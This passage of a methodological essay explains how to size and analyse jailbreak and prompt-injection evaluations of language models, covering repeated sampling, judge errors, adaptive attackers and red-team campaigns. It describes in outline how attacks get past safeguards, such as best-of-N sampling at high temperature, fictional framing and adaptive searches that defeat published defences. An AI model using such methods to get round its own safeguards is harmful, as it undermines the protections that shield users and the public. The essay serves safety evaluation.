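The figure of 53 may still be too low for claims about requests beyond those ten, because Waibl and colleagues grouped prompts only by request. Prompts that use the same attack technique may also succeed or fail together.

### New requests, new templates or more repeats

A test that combines requests with templates can grow in three ways. Suppose an evaluator tries every combination of *B* base requests and *T* templates, with *K* responses to each. The item variance then has three parts: some requests are easier to get answered, some templates work better, and some templates suit particular requests. The variance of the average success rate is

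request variance/*B* + template variance/*T* + combination variance/(*BT*) + response variance/(*BTK*)

For example, let the request and template variances each be 0.009, the combination variance 0.042 and the response variance 0.03. These add up to the 0.09 of a 10% success rate, and give a correlation of 0.1 between prompts that share either a request or a template. The designs below all use 400 responses:

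| Base requests | Templates | Responses per prompt | Standard error, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 400, each used once | 1 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 40, each used on ten requests | 1 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 20, in every combination | 1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 40, in every combination | 1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10, in every combination | 4 | 4.8 |

Combining every request with every template easily produces many prompts, but it is an inefficient way to learn about attacks in general. With 20 requests and 20 templates, the standard error is more than twice that of 400 unrelated prompts. With only ten requests, adding templates could never bring the standard error below 3 points, because the request variance divided by ten would remain.

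New templates cost more than new prompts, so some reuse makes sense. If requests are plentiful, the best number of prompts per template is

*m* = √((cost of a new template/cost of another prompt) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

When *ρ* is 0.1 and a new template costs nine times as much as another prompt, the best number of prompts per template is nine. The formula for this number has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' rule for how often to repeat each item.

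Comparing two versions requires the variances of the gap between their jailbreak rates instead. If the new training blocks some templates completely and doesn't affect others, most of that variance will be between templates, so adding templates will be the best use of the budget.

Published test sets leave out many possible requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used jailbreak sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, many with repetitive wording. Researchers often use even smaller subsets, some with as few as 40 prompts.

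### One attempt or many

Repeated attempts add little to an estimate of the average success rate when most of the variance is between prompts, but an attacker may need only one success. Many studies therefore count a request as broken if any of *N* attempts succeeds. For a single prompt with success probability *p* and independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

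That formula works with a test set's average success rate only if every prompt has the same probability of success. An earlier section described set A, in which a tenth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, and set B, in which every prompt works 10% of the time. Set C lies between them. Its probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, so most prompts hardly ever work and a few nearly always do.

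| Attempts per prompt | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | 53% |

Sets A and B are the two extremes. If the average rate on one attempt is 10%, the rate within ten attempts can be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

The number of attempts can therefore determine which of two versions looks safer. Suppose that 10% of prompts always break the old version and the rest never do, while every prompt breaks the new version 7% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, the new version looks safer because its jailbreak rate is 7%, compared with 10% for the old one. But within ten attempts, 52% of prompts break the new version at least once, while the old version's rate is still 10%.

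Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two small Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each of many sampling settings. The success rate on a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to work, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single response, but even a small chance per response makes at least one success in 49 much more likely.

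The same group criticised a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack, which varied the sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%, and the other, which added an optimised string of text to the prompt, had a success rate of 31%. But the first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. With 392 independent attempts, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success.

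They recommend a baseline in which the unmodified request gets as many attempts as the attack. In their test, sending each request 50 times at a high temperature jailbroke Llama 2 7B on 83% of 160 requests. A published comparison had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks against that model, with about 50 attempts each, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

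The share of prompts that succeed can also be mistaken for the share of responses that do. Anthropic's figure for Claude 2, 4 in 328 (1.2%), is the share of prompts that worked at least once in five responses. The rate per response could be anything from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%), if each of the four prompts worked once, to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%), if each worked every time. Kaur notes that one of the four disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which rules out both extremes. A later model tested with one response per prompt could therefore score well below 1.2% without being any safer.

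### Predicting success over more attempts

Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method puts each request's observed success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts, and averages the results across requests. It predicts too few successes because it treats a request that failed on all 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

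Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to the success probabilities of all the requests together. If *S* is the share of requests broken within *n* attempts, the predicted share within *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

where *α* is the first parameter of the Beta distribution. In set C, *α* is 0.1 and 41% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.59 × 0.1^0.1, or 53%, within 1,000. A larger *α* means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe this the other way round, but their formulas are clear.)

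They tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the 15th.

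Their formula is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken prompts by the same factor. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that whether a power law holds depends on the hardest prompts. The unbroken share falls slowly, as a power law, if some prompts have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, but exponentially if every prompt has at least some minimum chance of success. With a minimum of 1% per attempt, for example, no more than about 0.004% of prompts would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. In their experiments, the pattern was a power law when no attack string was added to the prompt. Adding one made it exponential in a small Llama model but not in a stronger GPT model.

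Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both patterns. In Biroli's model, the power law's exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a forecast with a fixed exponent will predict too few successes. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' forecasts, which were too low in 9 of 12 cases, though usually by only a point or two. Biroli fitted the model to results from small open language models using up to 100 variants of each prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 10,000 variants.

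Biroli also argues that the exponential pattern may come from the limited size of the test sets. A list of 400 prompts has a hardest prompt. If that prompt has any chance of working, it eventually accounts for most of the remaining failures, which then shrink exponentially with further attempts. A wider population may always contain harder prompts, so its curve need not become exponential even when the curve for the fixed set does.

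An "attempt" can mean a new variant of a prompt or a repeated response to the same variant, and Biroli separates the two. Ten responses to one variant share whatever advantage that variant has, so they form a cluster. Sampling one response to each of 100 variants is therefore a different test from sampling ten responses to each of ten variants, even though both use 100 responses per request.

All of these formulas assume that the attacker does not choose later attempts in the light of earlier responses.

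### How judge errors change the sample size

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. If the true success rate is *α* (no longer the Beta parameter), the rate that the judge reports will be, on average,

sensitivity × *α* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *α*)

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and the true jailbreak rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 5.85%, made up of 0.9 points from real successes and 4.95 points from false positives. If the true rate is 0.5%, the measured rate will be 5.43%. Halving the true rate therefore lowers the measured rate by less than half a point, and most of the measured successes are false positives in both cases.

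The judge has shrunk the gap from 0.5 points to 0.425 and made the variance about seven times as large. With these rates in the earlier formula for separate samples, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 46,000 prompts per version instead of 4,670. Nearly all of the increase comes from the false alarms:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Prompts per version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 4,670 |
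| 90% | 100% | about 5,200 |
| 90% | 99.9% | about 6,000 |
| 90% | 99% | about 13,000 |
| 90% | 95% | about 46,000 |

The problem is less severe when attacks succeed more often. For a drop from 10% to 7%, the same judge's errors raise the required number of prompts per version from 1,353 to about 2,600.

Giving both versions the same prompts may not help much when the judge is imperfect. With a perfect judge, the earlier paired test needed about 1,580 prompts to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, assuming the new version introduced no new weaknesses. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes its errors independently, it will give the two versions different verdicts on 9.5% of the prompts that neither answers harmfully, and the test will need about 43,000 prompts. Errors that the judge repeats on both versions' refusals would do less harm because they would cancel.

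An easier solution is to have people check the responses that the judge flags. If they remove all the false alarms and no real successes, specificity rises to 100% and about 5,200 prompts per version are enough. The judge would flag about 300 responses from each version, which is few enough to read.

An evaluator can also solve the formula for the true rate:

*α* = (reported rate − (1 − specificity))/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

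This removes the bias if the error rates are right, but it does not restore the lost power, because it multiplies the gap and its standard error by the same factor. When successes are rare, the corrected rate is also very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the true rate is 1% and the judge's specificity is 94%, an evaluator who assumes 95% will estimate 2.2%. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 failed attacks with reliable human labels.

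Judge errors build up over repeated attempts too. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as broken within 50 attempts, if its errors were independent and no attack worked. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the figure would reach 40% within ten attempts. A judge that looks accurate on single responses may therefore be useless for a test that counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds.

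A larger sample does not correct the bias that arises when a judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose both versions have a true jailbreak rate of 10%, but the new version words its refusals more plainly, which raises the judge's specificity from 95% to 98%. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, the expected measured rates are 13.5% for the old version and 10.8% for the new one. Adding prompts would make this false improvement more likely to reach statistical significance.

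Chouldechova and colleagues give evidence that such differences occur. Researchers in one study noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which their judges often misclassified as harmful but rarely did with other models' safe responses. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for a Claude Haiku model and 40% for a Claude Sonnet model, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Unless the two judges defined success differently, at least one of them must have made different errors on the two models.

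### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity validly. For two versions of a model, this means using the same requests, attacker resources, number of attempts, way of combining attempts and definition of success. Using the same judge helps, but the evaluator also has to check the judge's error rates on each version separately.

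The requests have to be harmful as well as identical. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten requests about political activities in a published set of 160. Jailbreaks had seemed especially effective against OpenAI's models in this category, but they found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that became more willing to answer the harmless ones would appear less safe.

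Nguyen and colleagues show that the attempt budget can affect which attack appears stronger. On the small model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with up to 25 responses per request, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with a single response. When each could have up to five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

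Changing the judge had an even larger effect. When attacks were translated into languages with little training data, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of them as successful, but a language model that checked whether the answer was useful counted only 2.7%. Many of the responses that the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English. The two figures cannot be compared because the first measures whether the model refused and the second measures whether it helped.

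Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the model's weights. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

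A developer who compares a new version with last year's published figure may therefore be comparing two test set-ups. Using a judge with the same name may not be enough if another company runs it. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. Most systems' results had changed by less than two points, but GPT-5.2's detection rate on harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points for reasons they could not identify. The safest approach is to run both versions again at the same time with the same set-up. If the old version is no longer available, the developer can at least apply the current judge to its saved responses, provided someone recorded every attempt and not just the final rate.

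## Why adaptive attacks are not independent draws

The standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in *n* attempts when three conditions hold: every attempt has the same chance of success, no result affects a later one, and the evaluator chooses *n* without looking at the results. A script that sends 400 unrelated, prewritten prompts can nearly meet these conditions. An adaptive attacker, a person or program that chooses each attempt based on earlier responses, can violate all three.

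### Learning during a campaign

A campaign is one complete run of an attacker from a fresh start. Suppose a campaign consists of 100 attempts. The first 50 fail, then the attacker finds a method that works and the other 50 succeed. The success rate is 50%, and the formula for independent attempts gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. But the next attacker might never find the method and score 0%, or might know it from the start and score 100%.

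The true uncertainty depends on how attackers discover a working method. Suppose each attempt in a 100-attempt campaign has a 2% chance of revealing the method, and every attempt works from then on. The average success rate across campaigns is then 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. About 13% of campaigns have no successes, and 18% have success rates above 90%. The 100 attempts in one campaign therefore give about as much information about the average success rate as two independent attempts.

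The record of a single campaign cannot show how much the success rate would vary if the campaign were repeated. An attacker working through a fixed list might produce the same 50 failures and 50 successes because the first half of the list never works and the second half always does. Every repeat would then give exactly 50%, so the correct standard error would be zero. Kaur therefore counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert bases each probe on the last. Kaur thinks counting them as a hundred trials is the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour.

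Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much an attacker can learn. Tava trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for success, while also retraining the target, a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, to resist. Tava then tested the attacker on 26 harmful requests against the original Phi-4-mini. Across three training runs, the attacker's first-try success rate rose from 0–4% to 58–81%. Because that target stayed fixed, the whole increase came from the attacker.

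Three training runs that differed only in their random seeds each generated 36,864 attacks, with overall success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. The highest and lowest rates are 16 points apart, although the binomial standard error for each is at most a quarter of a point. The attacks also grew more alike, with the average distance between embeddings of attacks on the same request falling by 37% to 39% by the end of training. Later attacks therefore probably added less new information than earlier ones, as happens with prompts that share a template.

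### Stopping at the first success

Attackers often stop once they succeed, which causes bias even if they learn nothing. Suppose that every attempt independently has a 10% chance of success and that each campaign ends with its first success. An evaluator scores each campaign as one success divided by the number of attempts, then averages the scores. One campaign in ten succeeds immediately and scores 100%. Those campaigns alone contribute 10 points to the average, and all the others add to it. For a success rate of *p*, the expected average is

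(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ln(1/*p*)

which is about 26% when *p* is 10%. When *p* is 7%, it is about 20%, so this method would also nearly double the gap between the two versions in the running example. Dividing total successes by total attempts over many campaigns would give close to the right answer, because the average campaign lasts ten attempts.

A limit on attempts can also make the success rate per attempt look too high. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The attacking model had up to five attempts at each scenario, and its successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average. That average leaves out every scenario where all five attempts failed, so dividing 1 by 1.67 to get a 60% chance of success per attempt would be a mistake. If the true rate were 10%, successful attacks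 within the five-attempt limit would take 2.8 attempts on average, and the same calculation would give 36%.

Evaluators can also decide when to end a whole study based on its results. Under the criterion Tava had set, the attacks had lost diversity only if the entire confidence interval for their remaining spread was below 75% of the original. No run met this criterion after eight rounds of training, though one missed by only 0.004. Tava ended training after the twelfth round, partly for budget reasons, and after results from a recent checkpoint had shown all three intervals below 75%. The measurements fluctuated a good deal, and in one run the figure had recovered from 66% to 83% within two updates. Stopping at a low point tends to exaggerate a fall, so Tava warns that the study's intervals and p-values may be too optimistic.

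### Frozen attack sets

Red teams often save the attacks that worked on one version of a model and run them again on the next. This can make an unchanged model look safer. If every attack works 30% of the time, the success rate on the saved attacks will appear to fall from 100% to about 30%.

The success rate falls less on the rerun when some prompts are reliably better than others. A prompt with success probability *p* enters the saved set with probability *p* and then works again with probability *p*, so the expected success rate on the rerun is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. In the running example, 28 of the 40 prompts that succeeded against the old version succeeded again on a second run, so a frozen set of those 40 would show a fall from 100% to 70% without any change to the model.

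On the new version, 20 of the 40 prompts worked. A developer who compared 40 with 20 would report that successful attacks had halved, but in the full test they fell by only 30%, from 40 to 28. Rerunning the old version gives a fairer comparison, 28 against 20, but still leaves out the eight prompts that broke only the new version, because none of them entered the set.

Those missing attacks matter more when the attacker has adapted to the old version. Suppose each version has 100 weaknesses, 50 of them shared, and a long search against the old version finds all 100 of its weaknesses. Only half of the saved attacks will work on the new version, so it will look twice as safe. Searching the new version instead and replaying the attacks found there on the old one would make the old version look twice as safe.

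Patching the known attacks widens the gap between the success rate on the frozen set and the success rate of a real attacker. If the developer trains the new version to resist 45 of the 50 shared weaknesses, the success rate on the frozen set drops to 5%. The patch helps, but 55 weaknesses remain. If there are 10,000 possible approaches and an attacker tries 200 at random, they have an 87% chance of hitting at least one weakness in the old version and still a 67% chance in the patched one. An attacker who learned from the responses would probably do better.

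Using one model to choose test cases can cause a similar problem in comparisons between models. Dingeto and Leeney filtered their 215 scenarios using Anthropic's Claude Haiku, so they treat their success rates as upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the models instead. Attacks succeeded on 79.5% of scenarios against Haiku and 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the filter kept scenarios because they worked on Haiku, it may also have widened that gap.

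### How far static and adaptive tests disagree

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it to that defence and used a lot of compute. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against one defence, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark and 96% of the time under adaptive search in the same setting. A filter called PIGuard did somewhat better, but 71% of attacks succeeded against it. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively broke every scenario.

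These results show that a system can have a low static rate and still have almost no resistance to a determined attacker. They do not show how much of the difference comes from adaptation, because the adaptive attackers also had more attempts and put in more effort. For instance, the contest result counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded.

Dingeto and Leeney tried to separate the effect of retries from the effect of adaptation in an experiment with a sample of 96. Allowing retries raised the success rate by 13.6 points over a single attempt. Letting the attacker adapt to feedback raised it by another 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 21). The benefit of adaptation was therefore not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a large benefit.

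He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared static and adaptive attacks on existing defences for two small open models. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most successful attack of each type. On one model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 points.

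Selection explains some of that increase. The static attacks faced 420 cases, while the adaptive ones faced only 40, which the researchers call a "vulnerable subset". Taking the best of six adaptive attacks on so few cases adds to the bias. If all six had a true success rate of 30% and their results were unrelated, the highest measured rate would still average about 39%. He and colleagues also built a defence that kept the success rates of all six attacks below 10%. Nasr and colleagues think such a test can establish only that the attacks failed to break the defence.

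*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed ways of disguising a request succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively.

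The static and adaptive rates have different denominators, because the static test counted each of the six disguises as a separate attempt, while the adaptive test counted a whole search as one. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 involved at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the total. Counted by request, the adaptive search succeeded on at least eight times as many, whereas the published percentages suggest fifty times. About half of the search's successes against Fable 5 came at the first of three steps, presumably before the attacking model had any response to learn from. Better attacks may therefore explain as much of the gap as adaptation does.

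Adaptive searches sometimes do worse than static attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, reports this mainly for weak defences, where a blunt command works better than a subtle one. A real attacker could try the blunt command too, and so achieve at least the higher of the two success rates. A low score for an adaptive search may mean only that the search was poor.

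### The precedent of fuzzing

After an attack campaign without a success, an evaluator may want to know how likely the attacker would be to succeed by continuing. Software testers have studied the same question for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. A blackbox fuzzer generates every input the same way, while a greybox fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, saves the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to make more.

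In blackbox fuzzing, testers use the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of program parts that exactly one input has reached by the total number of inputs. If five parts have each been reached by only one of 10,000 inputs, the next input should reach about 0.0005 new parts on average. That figure serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal an error.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. They call the cause adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign because the fuzzer builds on what it has already found. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer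 to actually reach that level.

Suppose an error appears only when an input has two rare features, each occurring independently in 1 in 10,000 inputs. A blackbox fuzzer has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing both at once, so a million more inputs give it only a 1% chance of finding the error. A greybox fuzzer can save the first input that has one of the features and keep altering it. If the alterations preserve that feature, the chance per input rises to 1 in 10,000, and a million inputs will almost certainly find the error. A jailbreaker who gets a partial answer and builds on it has a similar advantage, which the earlier failures would not have revealed.

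The bias does not always make testers too confident. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) note that standard estimators may be too high or too low when the fuzzer adapts. When they accounted for adaptation, the error in their forecasts of new discoveries fell by at least a factor of ten for four of the five programs they studied.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found a different reason that the Good–Turing estimator substantially overstates the risk, even when the inputs are independent. One input often reaches many new parts of a program at once. In their hypothetical example, a single input that reaches about a thousand new parts raises the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is above 1 and therefore useless as an upper limit on a probability. Treating each input, rather than each part of the program,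 as the unit reduced the typical error to a fifth.

According to *STADS* (2018), which models software testing as a search for new species, adaptive bias is large at the start of a campaign and shrinks as discoveries slow down. This is only mildly reassuring for red teaming because fuzzers can run thousands of tests per second, while a human red team that makes a few hundred attempts may never get past the early stage. People can also think of an entirely new approach after a long run of failures.

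### The average prompt and the worst one

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that what an attack success rate estimates depends partly on the attacker's resources. A static test estimates the average success rate over a set or population of prompts, while an adaptive test estimates the chance that a particular kind of attacker with a given budget will achieve a goal. Even a perfect estimate of the average would not describe what an adaptive attacker can do, because the attacker searches for the prompts that work best instead of sampling them at random. The error bars for the 400 prompts in the running example therefore do not cover the attacker's chance of success, whether they are for the fixed set or for the wider population.

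Suppose the responses in the running example never vary, so that 40 of the 400 prompts always break the old version and 28 always break the new one. An attacker who tries the prompts in random order needs an average of 9.8 attempts to break the old version and 13.8 to break the new one, and can then reuse the successful prompt every time. The improvement from 10% to 7% therefore adds about four attempts to this attacker's search. A larger test would measure the 3-point gap more precisely but would not make the new version harder to break.

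Nasr and colleagues share the usual view in computer security that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, but many attackers are not strong. Some people copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up if it fails, and some automated misuse repeats the same prompts. For a developer worried about these attackers, the success rate of jailbreaks now in circulation is close to the right measure, and a fall in that rate is real progress.

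This reply has some support even among those who favour adaptive testing. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks. When a static attack outperforms its search, *AutoDojo* interprets this as a sign that an average attacker with a limited budget would struggle to do better. In Franco's results, static and adaptive tests both rank Fable 5 as more resistant than Opus 4.8, though agreement on one pair of models is weak evidence that static rankings are reliable.

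The reply holds only if adapting an attack takes skill, which is less true than it used to be. Franco's attacks came from openly downloadable models with their safeguards removed, run by open-source software without a human expert guiding the search. Someone who could not devise a jailbreak unaided may still be able to run a program that adapts its attacks.

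## Sizing and analysing tests with adaptive attackers

When attackers learn from each attempt, a developer can count whole campaigns instead of single attempts. A campaign either breaks the model or runs out of budget, and the success rate is the share of campaigns that break it. Kaur counts a hundred dependent probes as one trial and requires a second trial to use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

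### The campaign protocol

A campaign success rate describes a model and a kind of attacker together, so the developer has to fix several things in advance:

- who the attackers are and how skilled they are;
- what tools they have, such as attack software or other models;
- what they know at the start, including any jailbreaks that worked on earlier versions;
- how many hours, attempts or dollars each campaign gets;
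- what counts as success, and whether the campaign ends there;
- how each campaign starts afresh, with no memory of the others.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which participants received ten forbidden queries and could use any technique they liked. A jailbreak counted only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. The effective sample size for judging how repeatable the result is is closer to 183 than to the number of prompts they sent, and it is smaller still if participants shared ideas.

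Automated attackers are easier to reset than people. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested programs that choose which jailbreak to try next, with up to five attempts per harmful query. The programs that learned as they went worked through the queries in five different orders. Before each order, the researchers erased what the programs had learned. Within an order, what a program learned from one query could help it with the next, so each order is one campaign, however many queries it contains.

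### How many campaigns

The earlier formula for separate samples also works for campaigns. The table shows how many campaigns a developer needs for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column assumes 30 hours per campaign.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Campaigns per version | Total hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 50% | 17 | 1,020 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 | 3,540 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 | 11,820 |

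These numbers rely on the bell-curve approximation, which overstates power for such small samples. With 17 campaigns per version, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two small groups, has only about 63% power to detect a fall from 90% to 50%. Reaching 80% power takes 23 campaigns per version for that fall, and about 70 for a fall from 90% to 70%.

Thirty hours is a realistic length for a campaign against a well-defended model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on that system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The total would cover the first row of the table but only half of the second.

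### Variation between attackers

The table assumes that a different attacker runs each campaign. Suppose instead that five people each run 12 campaigns against the old version, and another five do the same against the new one. If the outcomes of one person's campaigns have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2. The 60 campaigns against each version then provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. That is enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, but not nearly enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%.

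More campaigns by the same people would not help much. Even with unlimited campaigns, the gap would still have a standard error of √(0.2 × (0.09 + 0.21)/5), or 11 percentage points, because of the choice of people. The smallest fall the test could reliably detect would be about 31 points. Recruiting more people would reduce this uncertainty. The developer can ignore it only if the claim is about only those ten people, just as item variance does not matter for a claim about a fixed list of prompts.

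Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safeguards from 22 language models and used the models to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against most targets, success fell rapidly once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who tests a new, more capable version with last year's attacking model may therefore record a drop in jailbreak rate that might not hold against criminals using a newer model.

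Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives reasons to doubt this. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and Davies credits the improvements to engineering effort instead. Four early Llama models in the larger study fit this view, since they were much harder to break than their capability predicted. The forecast is also based on only four automated methods, whereas people carry what they learn from one harmful request to the next. The finding that stronger models make stronger attackers is better supported than the forecast about people.

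When a developer trains a model to attack, the training run adds another source of variation. Tava's confidence intervals account for the choice of test requests but treat each trained attacker as fixed. For a claim about attackers trained this way, the sample size is three, the number of training runs.

### Random assignment

Comparisons between red-teaming exercises can mislead when the exercises differ. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older filtering system and 2 in 226,000 queries to its successor. They compare rates per thousand queries because testers put unequal effort into the systems, and the newer system's rate is less than half the older one's. But the two systems protected different Claude models, although the researchers argue that the choice of model made little difference. For a third system, they also changed the questions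 and the rewards.

The counts are also small. If vulnerabilities were found independently at the same rate per query in both systems, the older system would have at least 13 of the 15 about 25% of the time. Queries within a campaign depend on one another, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

A developer can avoid the first problem by assigning campaigns to versions at random. Suppose 20 attackers are split evenly between two versions, and 9 break the old version while 3 break the new one. Under the sharp null hypothesis, every campaign would have ended the same way against either version, so the same 12 attackers would have succeeded under any assignment, and nine of them were assigned to the old version by chance. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 people into two groups of ten, and 3,652 of them give a gap of six or more successes in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.02.

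The probabilities in this randomization test come from the developer's own random draw, so the test does not require the assumption that prompts or attackers were sampled from a larger population. However, its conclusion applies only to those 20 attackers, with the tools and time they had.

Neither the attackers nor the judges should know which version of the model each attacker has. An attacker who hears that a model has new safeguards may try harder or give up sooner. Attackers on the same version must also not share their discoveries, since one breakthrough could otherwise produce ten successes.

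### When each attacker tries both versions

In a crossover design, every attacker runs one campaign against each version. This removes differences in general skill from the comparison, but what attackers learn in the first campaign may help them in the second. If everyone attacks the old version first, the new one may look weaker than it is.

Randomizing the order solves the problem only if the first campaign helps the second by the same amount in either order. Suppose fresh attackers would break the old version 80% of the time and the new one 50% of the time. Attackers learn more from the old version because it is easier to break. Practice on it raises success against the new version to 80%, while practice on the new version raises success against the old one only to 90%. The gap is then zero for attackers who start with the old version (80% on both) and 40 points for those who start with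 the new one (90% on the old, 50% on the new). The average gap is 20 points, although the true gap for fresh attackers is 30.

The developer can avoid this bias by comparing only each attacker's first campaign, but that discards half of the data and leaves a study with separate attackers for each version. A crossover therefore makes most sense for automated attackers whose memory the developer can erase.

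### Time to first success

A yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish a model that takes ten minutes to jailbreak from one that takes a week. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in a newer model as in one released six months earlier. Davies gives a similar comparison, in which the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

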